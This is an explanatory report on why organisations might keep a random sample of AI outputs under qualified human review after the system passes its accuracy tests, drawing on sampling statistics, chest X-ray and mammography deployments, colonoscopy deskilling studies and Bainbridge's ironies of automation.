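# Keeping human review samples on high-consequence AI systems after accuracy metrics no longer require them

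## What does it mean to keep human reviewers on a system that has passed its accuracy tests?

When an organisation starts using an AI system for medical images, benefit claims, credit applications or safety engineering, people usually check its outputs at first. Once the system has done well for long enough, they stop checking, or check only the cases it marks as doubtful. Fewer organisations keep sending a small share of ordinary outputs to qualified people, with no end date, even though test results no longer require it.

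A *high-consequence system* is an AI system whose errors can cause serious or irreversible harm. The *accuracy threshold* is the measured performance at which an organisation decides that people no longer need to check every output. The *retained review sample* is the share of outputs that qualified people still review after the system has met that threshold.

The stronger reason to keep a sample under human review is that somebody has to remain able to judge the work and be in a position to say that the system got it wrong. Catching errors is the more obvious reason but a fairly poor one, because reviewers who see a random 2% of the outputs will, on average, never see 98% of the errors. Nobody appears to have run a trial of a retained review sample, so the case relies on research in medicine, aviation and quality control, and on inference from it.

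### How a system passes, and how the reviewers leave

An accuracy test needs a set of cases and a reference answer for each. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, drew 522 chest X-rays at random from the files of one National Health Service trust, had two radiologists agree on whether each was normal, and compared an AI device's labels with theirs. Their main measure was the device's negative predictive value, the share of the X-rays it labelled normal that were normal. The reference answers in such a test are expert opinion, so an organisation that wants to test a new version in five years will again need experts who can read an X-ray without the device.

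The outcome also depends on where somebody sets the cut-off between "normal" and "abnormal". Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of AI that sorts X-rays without a radiologist. In one of them, a Danish study, the AI caught 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. A cut-off this strict saves little work, while a looser one saves more but misses more disease. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, would hold an autonomous reader to at least the competency standards that the Royal College of Radiologists sets for human reporters.

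*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, uses a stricter procedure. Developers choose a cut-off on one set of cases, freeze it, and test it on held-back cases. The system qualifies only if the 95% lower confidence bound, a deliberately pessimistic reading of the result, reaches the target. People handle the cases the system doesn't, and the calculation has to assume how often they get them right. That assumption affected the highest reachable reliability target more than the agents' own ability did. An accuracy threshold can therefore depend on an assumption about reviewers' competence, which will become less accurate if they fall out of practice.

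Passing an accuracy test once, in one place, is weak evidence that a system will be accurate in other settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports a pooled score of about 0.89 for AI readers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the expected score in a new setting ranges from 0.73 to 0.96.

Human review nonetheless shrinks once a system meets its accuracy threshold. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes how Recidiviz, a nonprofit that builds software for the corrections system, rolls out a tool that transcribes and organises officers' meetings with the people they supervise. At first, the tool is capped at 20 meetings a week, and staff read every output within two business days. When the cap rises to 50, they still read every output, alongside an automated evaluator. At 200, they read 10% of outputs, including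 every flagged one. On general release, the cap is removed, and people read the flagged outputs plus a sample of those the evaluator rated good. Each step requires error rates below a preset limit, and a sustained spike in errors sends the tool back a step.

### Four regimes and an example

Suppose, for illustration, that a system issues 100,000 outputs a year and gets 50 of them (0.05%) wrong. Each review takes a specialist six minutes, and the specialist's time costs $100 an hour. Keeping human review on 2% of outputs means 2,000 reviews a year, or 400 for each of five reviewers.

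The error rate, at least, has a real neighbour. In a Russian study of 575,549 X-rays, Vasilev and colleagues count 290 missed abnormalities, or 0.05% of all the images. (Measured against only the images that the AI cleared, the rate is nearer 0.09%, so it pays to ask what an error rate is a rate *of*.)

| Regime | What people see | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | Every output | 100,000 reviews, with one error in every 2,000 |
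| Exception routing | Only cases that the system or a rule flags as doubtful | As many reviews as there are flags; confident errors go unseen |
| Retained random sample | A fixed share drawn by chance, however confident the system is | 2,000 reviews, with one error expected among them |
| No review | Nothing | Errors surface through complaints, accidents or later outcomes |

Organisations have reasons besides saving money to give up full review, even though it sounds safest. A reviewer in the example would read for 200 hours, on average, between errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so checking very accurate output can become more expensive as accuracy improves.

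Human review is usually cut back to exception routing, in which people see only the cases the system does not clear. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist reading them. Every other examination still goes to at least one radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The largest published study behind the certificate covered 463,094 women, but it tested radiologists reading with AI support, not the arrangement now certified. Vara relies on automated monitoring that returns a site to full radiologist reading when signals such as the cancer detection rate leave set limits. Its announcement describes no human review of a sample of the cleared mammograms, and exception routing alone gives those mammograms no human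 review.

A random sample includes outputs that were not flagged. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend that people check outputs that score below a confidence threshold and also review a representative sample of all outputs to find kinds of failure that the automated tests do not yet cover.

When to review an output is a separate choice. A reviewer can stop an output before it takes effect, or recall the patient or reopen the claim afterwards if it is not too late. Badagi and colleagues send doubtful outputs to a person before anyone acts on them and review the sample periodically. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervising AI agents while they run, because they can take damaging or irreversible actions and checking their outputs does not reliably catch the errors.

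For a random sample, though, reviewing decisions before they take effect protects few people directly. Holding back all 2,000 cases in the example would intercept about one error a year. Timing has a larger effect on what the reviewer is allowed to do. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes a person who only reviews from one who can intervene and one who has final authority over the system's actions. Someone who reads last month's decisions only reviews, unless the organisation also lets that person reopen them.

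### What the sample is for

A retained review sample can serve four purposes, and a sample built for one of them may be useless for another.

Human reviewers can estimate the system's error rate, but they need a random sample of cases, since flagged cases are evidence only about flagged cases. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, separates a model's ability to rank transactions from the authority to act on the ranking, and proposes that analysts audit a random share of the transactions the system otherwise handles alone. Each audit adds to the evidence for automation but uses up some of the analysts' time that automation was supposed to free. The estimate also depends on the analysts' accuracy. *Coincident failure*, in which a checker and the system are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would predict, makes the system look better than it is.

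Continued human review can reveal changes that happen after a system passes its tests. Hospitals buy new scanners, the mix of patients shifts, and suppliers update models without notice. Inagaki says human evaluation at Recidiviz never stops because the underlying models change.

Keeping human reviewers can help people stay skilled. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill because a system now does the work. Preventing it presumably requires practice in *unaided judgement*, which means reaching a decision without seeing the system's answer. *Blind-first review* provides this practice by having reviewers record their judgement before they see the system's answer. Reviewers who see the answer first are open to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it themselves.

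Finally, keeping human reviewers can preserve a role whose holder has the standing to object. Without reviewers, an organisation has nobody whose job is to disagree. An *objection* is a reviewer's recorded disagreement with the system's output, and *adjudication* is the process that decides whether the reviewer or the system was right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) offers a test of whether the role is real: an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate is not reviewing. This test is unreliable at very low error rates. With 400 cases a year, each reviewer in the example would meet a genuine error about once in five years, so a perfect reviewer and an inattentive one could have the same record. The paper's other indicator is more reliable in such cases because it measures how many *seeded errors* a reviewer catches, which are known mistakes placed among the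 cases to test and exercise the reviewer.

Once a system's accuracy metrics are good, the reasons to keep human reviewers are to preserve their skill and standing. A low, steady error rate weakens the case for measuring it again, and automated monitors and later outcomes can help detect changes. But the reviewers' competence probably declines as the system improves, because the system takes over more of their work.

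Reviewers might get better practice from old cases with known answers than from live ones, which the system nearly always gets right. This is a fair objection to the argument from skill alone. It is weaker against the argument from standing, because practising on archived cases gives nobody a say over the system's current decisions.

### Bainbridge's argument

The worry about skill dates back at least to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses the operators of automated process plants and gives some examples from aircraft cockpits. Automation leaves these operators with the tasks of watching the automatic controls and taking over when the controls fail.

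Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have lost them. It also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people acquire only by acting and seeing what happens, and retrieve well only if they use it often. Operators are asked to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

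Watching is no easier, since even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator must also check that the automatic system is doing the job well, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, since it is hard to see on what basis a human monitor should accept or reject the machine's decision if human judgement was not good enough to make it.

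As one remedy, she proposed letting the operator control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, a precursor of the retained review sample. Where that was not possible, she recommended practice on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

She reported no trial of the hands-on remedy, and her operators had to act within seconds or minutes, whereas a benefits officer or radiologist can usually take time over a file. Her points about knowledge apply to such work more easily than her points about manual control. The impossible task she described also applies, and it is a reason against keeping the sample as well as for it, because practice can maintain reviewers' skill without raising it to the machine's level.

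Recent writers have applied the argument to AI, but most have not settled how much practice is enough. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) identifies missing feedback as another cause of lost expertise, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) calls for institutions to require regular practice without the system. Whether experts lose their skill this way is an empirical question.

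Vara compares its product to an autopilot, with radiologists who take back control when monitoring signals a need. Bainbridge was worried about that handover. Radiologists at such a site would still read the doubtful mammograms every day, but if they returned to full reading, they would also have to read the plainly normal ones, which they had stopped seeing.

### The proposal for chest X-rays

Nash and colleagues address that gap in the clearest recent statement of the idea. They write about the United Kingdom, which has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. AI could report the normal X-rays without a radiologist, but the law does not currently allow it. Hospitals check radiologists' work partly through discrepancy audits, which are not available when no radiologist reports the image. Relying on reports of harm would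 not be enough, because people report few of the incidents involving medical devices. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists could report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has classified as normal.

They also say that regular contact with normal X-rays helps radiologists stay confident in calling an image normal. A radiologist who sees only abnormal X-rays may start to draw the line between normal and abnormal in a different place. Randomly allocating normal X-rays, mixing the case list or taking more frequent breaks might reduce that risk. Trainees, who must learn what normal looks like, could second-report cases that the AI has identified as normal.

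Nash and colleagues do not combine the two suggestions, and one stream of X-rays would not automatically serve both. If the audit cases arrive separately, radiologists know what the AI concluded about each one and end up just confirming it. They would have to make a judgement if the same X-rays were mixed unmarked into the ordinary list. Nash and colleagues say that the drift is possible and that the remedy may help, but they report no trial of either. They also do not specify who decides when the radiologist and the AI disagree, or how large the random selection should be.

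## What can a small random sample reveal about the system?

The right size for a random sample depends on what an organisation hopes to learn from it. In the running example, a system issues 100,000 outputs a year, 0.05% of them wrong, and five reviewers read a random 2,000. We assume for now that the reviewers recognise every error they see.

The 2,000 outputs reviewed each year contain one error on average. Each output has a 99.95% chance of being right, so the chance that all 2,000 are right is 0.9995^2000, or about 37%. The reviewers together spend 200 hours a year on the sample and have about a 63% chance of finding at least one error.

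### What a year without errors proves

A clean sample doesn't mean that the system makes no errors. It does limit how many the system can plausibly be making, and the limit is easy to derive. Let p be the true error rate and n the number of outputs that people review. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. By convention, statisticians stop believing in a value of p once it would make a clean sample a one-in-twenty event:

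(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, an organisation that finds no errors in 2,000 reviews can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/2,000, or 0.15%. That limit is three times the true rate in the example, and would allow 150 errors a year when there are really 50. The 3 comes from using 95% confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* notes that researchers may want a different level. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the limit rises to 0.23%.

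To bring the bound down to 0.05%, reviewers would need 6,000 clean reviews, which would take three years of sampling. A system with an error rate of 0.05% has only a 5% chance of getting through 6,000 reviews without an error, so an organisation that demands this proof will nearly always fail a system that just meets its target. A single error also raises the bound. One error in 2,000 reviews, which is about as likely as none for such a system, is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.24%.

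The bound depends on the number of reviews, not on the share of outputs they represent. Reviewing 2% of 100,000 outputs means 2,000 reviews and gives a bound of 0.15%, while reviewing 2% of 5,000 means only 100 reviews and gives a bound of about 3%. Rules that fix a percentage, such as the American requirement to re-read 10% of negative cervical smears, therefore give a large laboratory much better information than a small one. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* objects to fixed percentages for a different reason, arguing that the right amount of review depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do.

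### Noticing that the system has got worse

A small sample is better at detecting a large deterioration. Suppose a software update raises the error rate tenfold, to 0.5%. Reviewers read about 167 outputs a month, so the chance that a month's sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.995^167, or about 57%. Over a quarter, with 500 reviews, the chance is about 92%. By then the system has issued about 125 wrong outputs, but if the organisation finds and fixes the cause, it can still prevent most of the errors the system would have made in the rest of the year.

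Reviewers miss some errors. If they catch 90% of the errors in the sample, the observed error rate will on average be a tenth lower than the true rate, and the rule of three's upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.9 × n).

| | Reviewers catch every error | Reviewers catch 90% | Reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding any error in a year, at an error rate of 0.05% | 63% | 59% | 39% |
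| Upper bound on the error rate after a year with no findings | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.30% |
| Chance of finding any error in a month, at 0.5% | 57% | 53% | 34% |
| Chance of finding any error in a quarter, at 0.5% | 92% | 90% | 71% |

A drop in the reviewers' catch rate from 100% to 90% makes little difference, and halving the sample would matter more. But the sample itself can't show which column of the table applies. Reviewers who find nothing may be checking a very good system or may have stopped looking properly. Seeded errors can measure the catch rate, but only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to seed. Coincident failure, where reviewers miss the same cases the system gets wrong, would make the real rate lower. The table also leaves out mistaken objections, which could easily outnumber the real errors on so accurate a system.

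An error in the sample also doesn't necessarily mean that the system has changed, because an unchanged system has a 22% chance of producing at least one error in a quarter's sample. An organisation that investigated every time would have a false alarm in most years. If it waited for two errors in a quarter, false alarms would fall to about 3% of quarters, but the chance of noticing the tenfold rise in the first quarter would fall from 92% to 71%.

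The sample cannot reliably detect smaller changes. If the error rate doubles to 0.1%, the system makes 50 more errors a year, but the two-error rule has only a 9% chance of being triggered in any given quarter. A test that detects a doubling about four times in five, with a false alarm about once in 25, requires roughly 18,000 reviews, which would take nine years to collect.

These limits help explain why monitoring practice is so unsettled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on practitioners' views from three workshops held by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and on a review of 87 papers. It lists drift as a barrier because drift is hard to detect, and reports that correct answers for live cases are often late, expensive or unavailable. It leaves open how often to monitor and how to divide the work between people and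 automated checks.

### Looking where the errors are

Reviewers can learn more from the same number of cases if they choose them well. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial AI model on 63,083 adult chest X-rays at five National Health Service hospital sites over 12 months. The trial was silent, so the model's labels played no part in patients' care. The model called 50,661 X-rays abnormal and 12,422 normal. Experts examined the cases where the model's label disagreed with the radiologist's report, set aside 412 caused by errors in the language software used for labelling, and identified 31 clinically significant misses.

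Storey and colleagues' miss rate of 0.05% is a share of all the X-rays, like the figure from the Russian study. The AI could miss disease only in the 12,422 X-rays it called normal, and among those the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400.

If the hospitals had relied on a 2% random sample of all the X-rays, radiologists would have read about 1,260, and the sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the 31 misses. The radiologists would have spent most of their time on X-rays that the AI had called abnormal. If they had drawn the same number at random from only the X-rays it had called normal, they would have read a tenth of those, with a 96% chance of including a miss.

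Even 31 is probably an undercount, because when the AI and the radiologist overlooked the same lesion, they agreed and no expert looked again. Most of the misses the experts did find involved subtle or overlapping lesions, which a reviewer is presumably also most likely to overlook.

*Stratified sampling* applies the same idea more generally. An organisation divides the outputs into groups, or strata, reads more from the dangerous or unusual ones, and then weights the results so that each group counts in proportion to its real size. Suppose that 5% of the outputs in the example concern unusual cases, and that these contain half of the 50 errors. A simple random sample of 2,000 would include about 100 unusual cases. If reviewers instead read 1,000 unusual and 1,000 ordinary ones, they would expect to find about five errors, where the simple sample finds one. Five errors in 2,000 would suggest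 an error rate of 0.25%, which is far too high, so the organisation has to reweight:

estimated error rate = 0.05 × (share wrong among unusual cases) + 0.95 × (share wrong among ordinary cases)

On average this gives the correct 0.05%, but the estimate is no more precise than the one from the simple sample, because half of the errors are still among the 95,000 ordinary outputs, which now get 1,000 reviews instead of 1,900. The best split for estimating the overall rate would be about 370 unusual cases and 1,630 ordinary ones, which reduces the variance by a little more than a quarter. An organisation should decide before it draws the sample whether it wants to find errors or estimate their rate, because the two goals need different designs.

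Calculating the best split of reviews between groups requires knowing the error rates that the reviews are meant to estimate. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Amazon researchers Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) therefore give each group reviews in proportion to its size. Within each group, they are more likely to select outputs that the system's own scores mark as doubtful, and they give errors found in those outputs correspondingly less weight. They tested the method in simulations on data with known answers. On a proprietary system with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 reviews chosen this way gave as precise an estimate as about 3,200 random ones.

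That is a large saving, although the error rate was nearly nine times the one in the example. The saving also depends on how well the scores predict errors. In a breast cancer dataset where the scores predicted errors poorly, choosing 50 cases by score alone did slightly worse than choosing at random. Using the groups as well made up for this, but Marsigli and Lopez de Haro warn that such a gain isn't guaranteed when the scores are misleading enough.

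### Why flagged cases are not enough

Reweighting works only if every output has some chance of selection, so reading only the doubtful outputs is not enough, even if they are more likely to be wrong. When reviewers read one in ten outputs of a certain kind, each error they find stands for ten. Exception routing gives the unflagged outputs no chance of selection, so reviewers cannot estimate how many errors those outputs contain, and they miss every mistake that the system makes confidently. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) bases its test on this point. To learn the error rate of a rule that decides which AI answers to release, experts have to evaluate answers that the rule would release.

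How much a flagging rule misses can depend on seemingly minor details of how the model is set up. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. She set the model up in eight reasonable ways, varying such things as the examples in the prompt and whether the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. But a hypothetical rule that sent a person any output with a confidence score below 0.99 would have flagged 41.0% of outputs under one set-up and 0.9% under another.

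In the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs. Accuracy was 83.6% among the unflagged outputs, against 69.6% overall. The flags were informative, but about a third of the labels that disagreed with the human coders would still have bypassed review. In a set-up where the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged 0.9% of outputs, and nearly all the disagreements would have bypassed review.

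Yorke cautions that her procedure may have read the score before the model had settled on its final label, so the result does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. A model that is right 70% of the time is also far below the accuracy threshold for a high-consequence system. Even so, two set-ups with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review under the same rule, and an organisation that looked only at flagged outputs could not have told which set-up had more errors among its unflagged outputs.

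Agreement between models cannot replace a human-reviewed random sample. All eight set-ups gave the same label to 191 questions that the human coders had labelled differently. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but if people reviewed only the cases on which models disagree, they would never see any of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same objection to reviewing only disagreements and recommends a permanent human-reviewed sample of ordinary, flagged and borderline cases. It also recommends recording the grader version and cut-off used for each sample, so that people can later tell whether the system changed or the scoring did.

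Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, reach a similar conclusion even though their work is an argument for selective review. They studied which parts of a scientific paper a human should assess when an AI has already assessed all of them. Using 3,408 conference submissions and ten aspects such as originality and clarity, they found that human judgements on three well-chosen aspects, combined with the AI's scores, predicted the paper's average rating about as well as human judgements on all ten. (They extracted the human judgements from old reviews by machine, so the result is probably optimistic.)

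Tan and colleagues' method never selected ethics and societal impact. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the old reviews discussed it, and a method that relies on variation in human judgements cannot detect the value of something people rarely mention. They recommend that people always assess such aspects, whatever the method selects. They also recommend random audits in which people review a fraction of cases in full, because the same AI error can recur in parts that no human examines. A fault in a model can affect every case of the same kind, unlike an inspector's slip, which usually affects one case.

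### What an average hides

Even a random sample measures an average, and two systems with nearly the same average can differ in dependability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI models six times on each of 544 easy questions, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure.

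OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 97.8% and 97.3% on a single try, but 92.4% and 86.9% on a stricter measure that counts a group of 16 tries as a failure if any one of them fails. The stricter score will therefore always be lower. The researchers also chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the failure rates do not carry over to ordinary work. But a reviewer who sees each output once gets only the single-try score.

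Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. An organisation can look for the second kind by running the sampled cases through the system several times and sending reviewers the cases where the answer changes. In Yorke's experiment, the label changed at least once over five identical runs for 5.4% of questions. Repeated runs will not expose an error that the system makes every time, so someone still has to read some of the stable answers.

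An average error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose that all 50 errors in the example fall on one group of 1,000 people, perhaps patients with an unusual implant. The overall error rate is still 0.05%, but the group's rate is 5%. A random 2% sample would include about 20 of these people, with a 36% chance that all 20 outputs were correct. That clean result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 14% in the group. If reviewers had known to sample this group separately and had read 100 of its cases, they would have had a 99% chance of finding an error.

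### When finding errors is reason enough

At $100 an hour, reviewing the example's sample costs $20,000 a year and finds one error on average. The sample is also too small to confirm the system's true accuracy or detect a doubling of its error rate. For a system this accurate, finding errors is rarely enough reason to keep a small random sample.

A small random sample can be enough if finding one error helps reviewers find many others. A reviewer who traces a wrong benefit decision to a misread form may find every other decision based on the same form, in which case the $20,000 buys far more than one correction. This is more likely with software than with human workers, for the reason Tan and colleagues give.

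The case is also stronger when no other check would reveal the errors. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies as silent 53% of the publicly reported AI incidents it could verify, meaning that the usual monitors of failed requests, response times and availability could look normal while the outputs were wrong. A person wrongly refused a benefit may never appeal. A missed tumour usually comes to light, but perhaps years later, whereas the sample could have given a warning within months.

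The same number of reviews can be more useful if they are well timed. The system in the example issues about 1,900 outputs a week. If an update raises the error rate tenfold, reviewers who read 500 outputs have a 92% chance of encountering an error, whether they read them all in the first week or spread them over a quarter. But the system will have made about ten errors by the end of the week, compared with 125 by the end of the quarter. Insurance Thought Leadership recommends increasing review after a change to the model or its data, a rise in complaints or a move into a new line of business. Organisations still need some reviews at other times, because suppliers do not always announce their changes.

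A higher error rate also makes random review more worthwhile. At a rate of 1%, 2,000 random reviews would find about 20 errors, at a cost of $1,000 per error found, and would put the true rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. Random review offers no such return when a system's error rate is steady at 0.05% and its mistakes have unrelated causes and soon come to light in other ways. The case for reviewing that system's outputs has to rest on how reviewing benefits the reviewers.

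## Do experts lose their judgement when a system does their work?

Paying to keep experts in practice makes sense only if they would otherwise lose their skill. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Few researchers have measured whether this happens. The most direct measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the live video. Hospitals can switch it off, so researchers can measure how well the doctors, called endoscopists, perform without it.

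### Two studies of colonoscopy

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same endoscopists worked both with and without it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 after the change. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

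Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The six more experienced endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

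The less experienced group's detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The apparent lasting improvement almost disappears when the analysis accounts for who did each examination. Three of the trainees with below-average detection did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no change in detection and a lower figure means a fall.

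| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| When the second unaided measurement took place | While they were using AI in about half of their other colonoscopies | After AI had gone |
| What counted as a detection | Any adenoma or cancer | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Experienced endoscopists, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
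| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Less experienced endoscopists, before and after | None took part | 31.9% and 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

### Why the results might differ

Part of the difference could be chance. The Norwegian interval for experienced endoscopists includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as bad as the Polish result. A rough calculation from the two intervals, which treats two different measures as if they were the same, gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between the studies, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Finding no significant loss in 13 people does not show that there was none.

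Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the effect may fade once endoscopists stop using AI. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The experienced Norwegians also did an average of 174 unaided colonoscopies each in the last phase, which gave them time to recover from an early dip before it could affect the average much.

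A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues makes this explanation less convincing. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published alongside it, the researchers followed endoscopists for three years and analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. The hospital used AI throughout, as in Poland, yet unaided detection did not fall. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas got better, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. But the study covered a single centre, and the team included developers of the software. The endoscopists could also have improved for ordinary reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

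The size of the polyps may matter more. The Polish measure counts adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian measure leaves out anything under 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. The endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. If endoscopists had started to overlook only small adenomas, detection would have fallen on the Polish measure and stayed roughly level on the Norwegian one. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither team tested it, and the numbers of advanced lesions are small.

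The adenoma detection rate may also be a poor measure of skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, reports that endoscopists found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths. That would be an effect of having AI switched on, not a loss of skill, but a doctor could score well on adenoma detection while getting worse at finding large adenomas and cancers.

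### How far to trust the Polish result

The centres changed in other ways when the software arrived. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Eligible colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they can't rule out that the endoscopists were simply working faster. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the missing times an important gap and thinks the two groups of patients probably still differ after statistical adjustment.

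In the second period, endoscopists using the AI also detected adenomas less often than endoscopists had before anyone had it (25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4%), although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Citing the low unaided rate, Budzyń and colleagues warn that AI trials exaggerate the benefit of AI if doctors in their comparison groups have already lost skill. That is possible, but hurried examinations or a different mix of patients could also explain why detection was lower both with and without AI.

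The fall was uneven. The rate at the centre that started highest dropped from 39.7% to about 28%, while the two lowest centres lost less. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually good one. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. On those figures, the five women account for roughly two-thirds of the missing detections. It is hard to see why AI would harm the women's skill so much more than the men's.

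Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss the possibility that the doctors' skills were changing regardless of AI, arguing that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time. The same reasoning counts against the idea that AI eroded their skills. The researchers propose that people used to AI support become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it, which is closer to a change of habit than a loss of skill. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A habit could form within weeks and disappear as quickly, which would also fit the Norwegian result.

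If the Polish endoscopists did lose skill, that weakens the case for a small retained review sample. They did 648 of the 1,382 later colonoscopies (47%) without AI, and detection still fell. If that much unaided work didn't protect their skill, a 2% sample seems unlikely to. But if detection fell because the work was hurried or the patients were different, the study provides almost no evidence of how much practice an expert needs.

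Both studies also concern a milder change than the one this report considers. An endoscopist using AI still steers the camera and looks at every image, whereas an expert may never see most of the cases once a high-consequence system has met its accuracy threshold. Nobody seems to have measured experts' unaided skill after that kind of change, and the loss of skill could well be larger.

Later reviews have not settled the question. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs testing but omits the Norwegian trial, which had already appeared. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another 2026 review, includes both and calls the evidence inconsistent. Budzyń and colleagues agree that they raised a hypothesis but did not prove it.

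### Which skills fade

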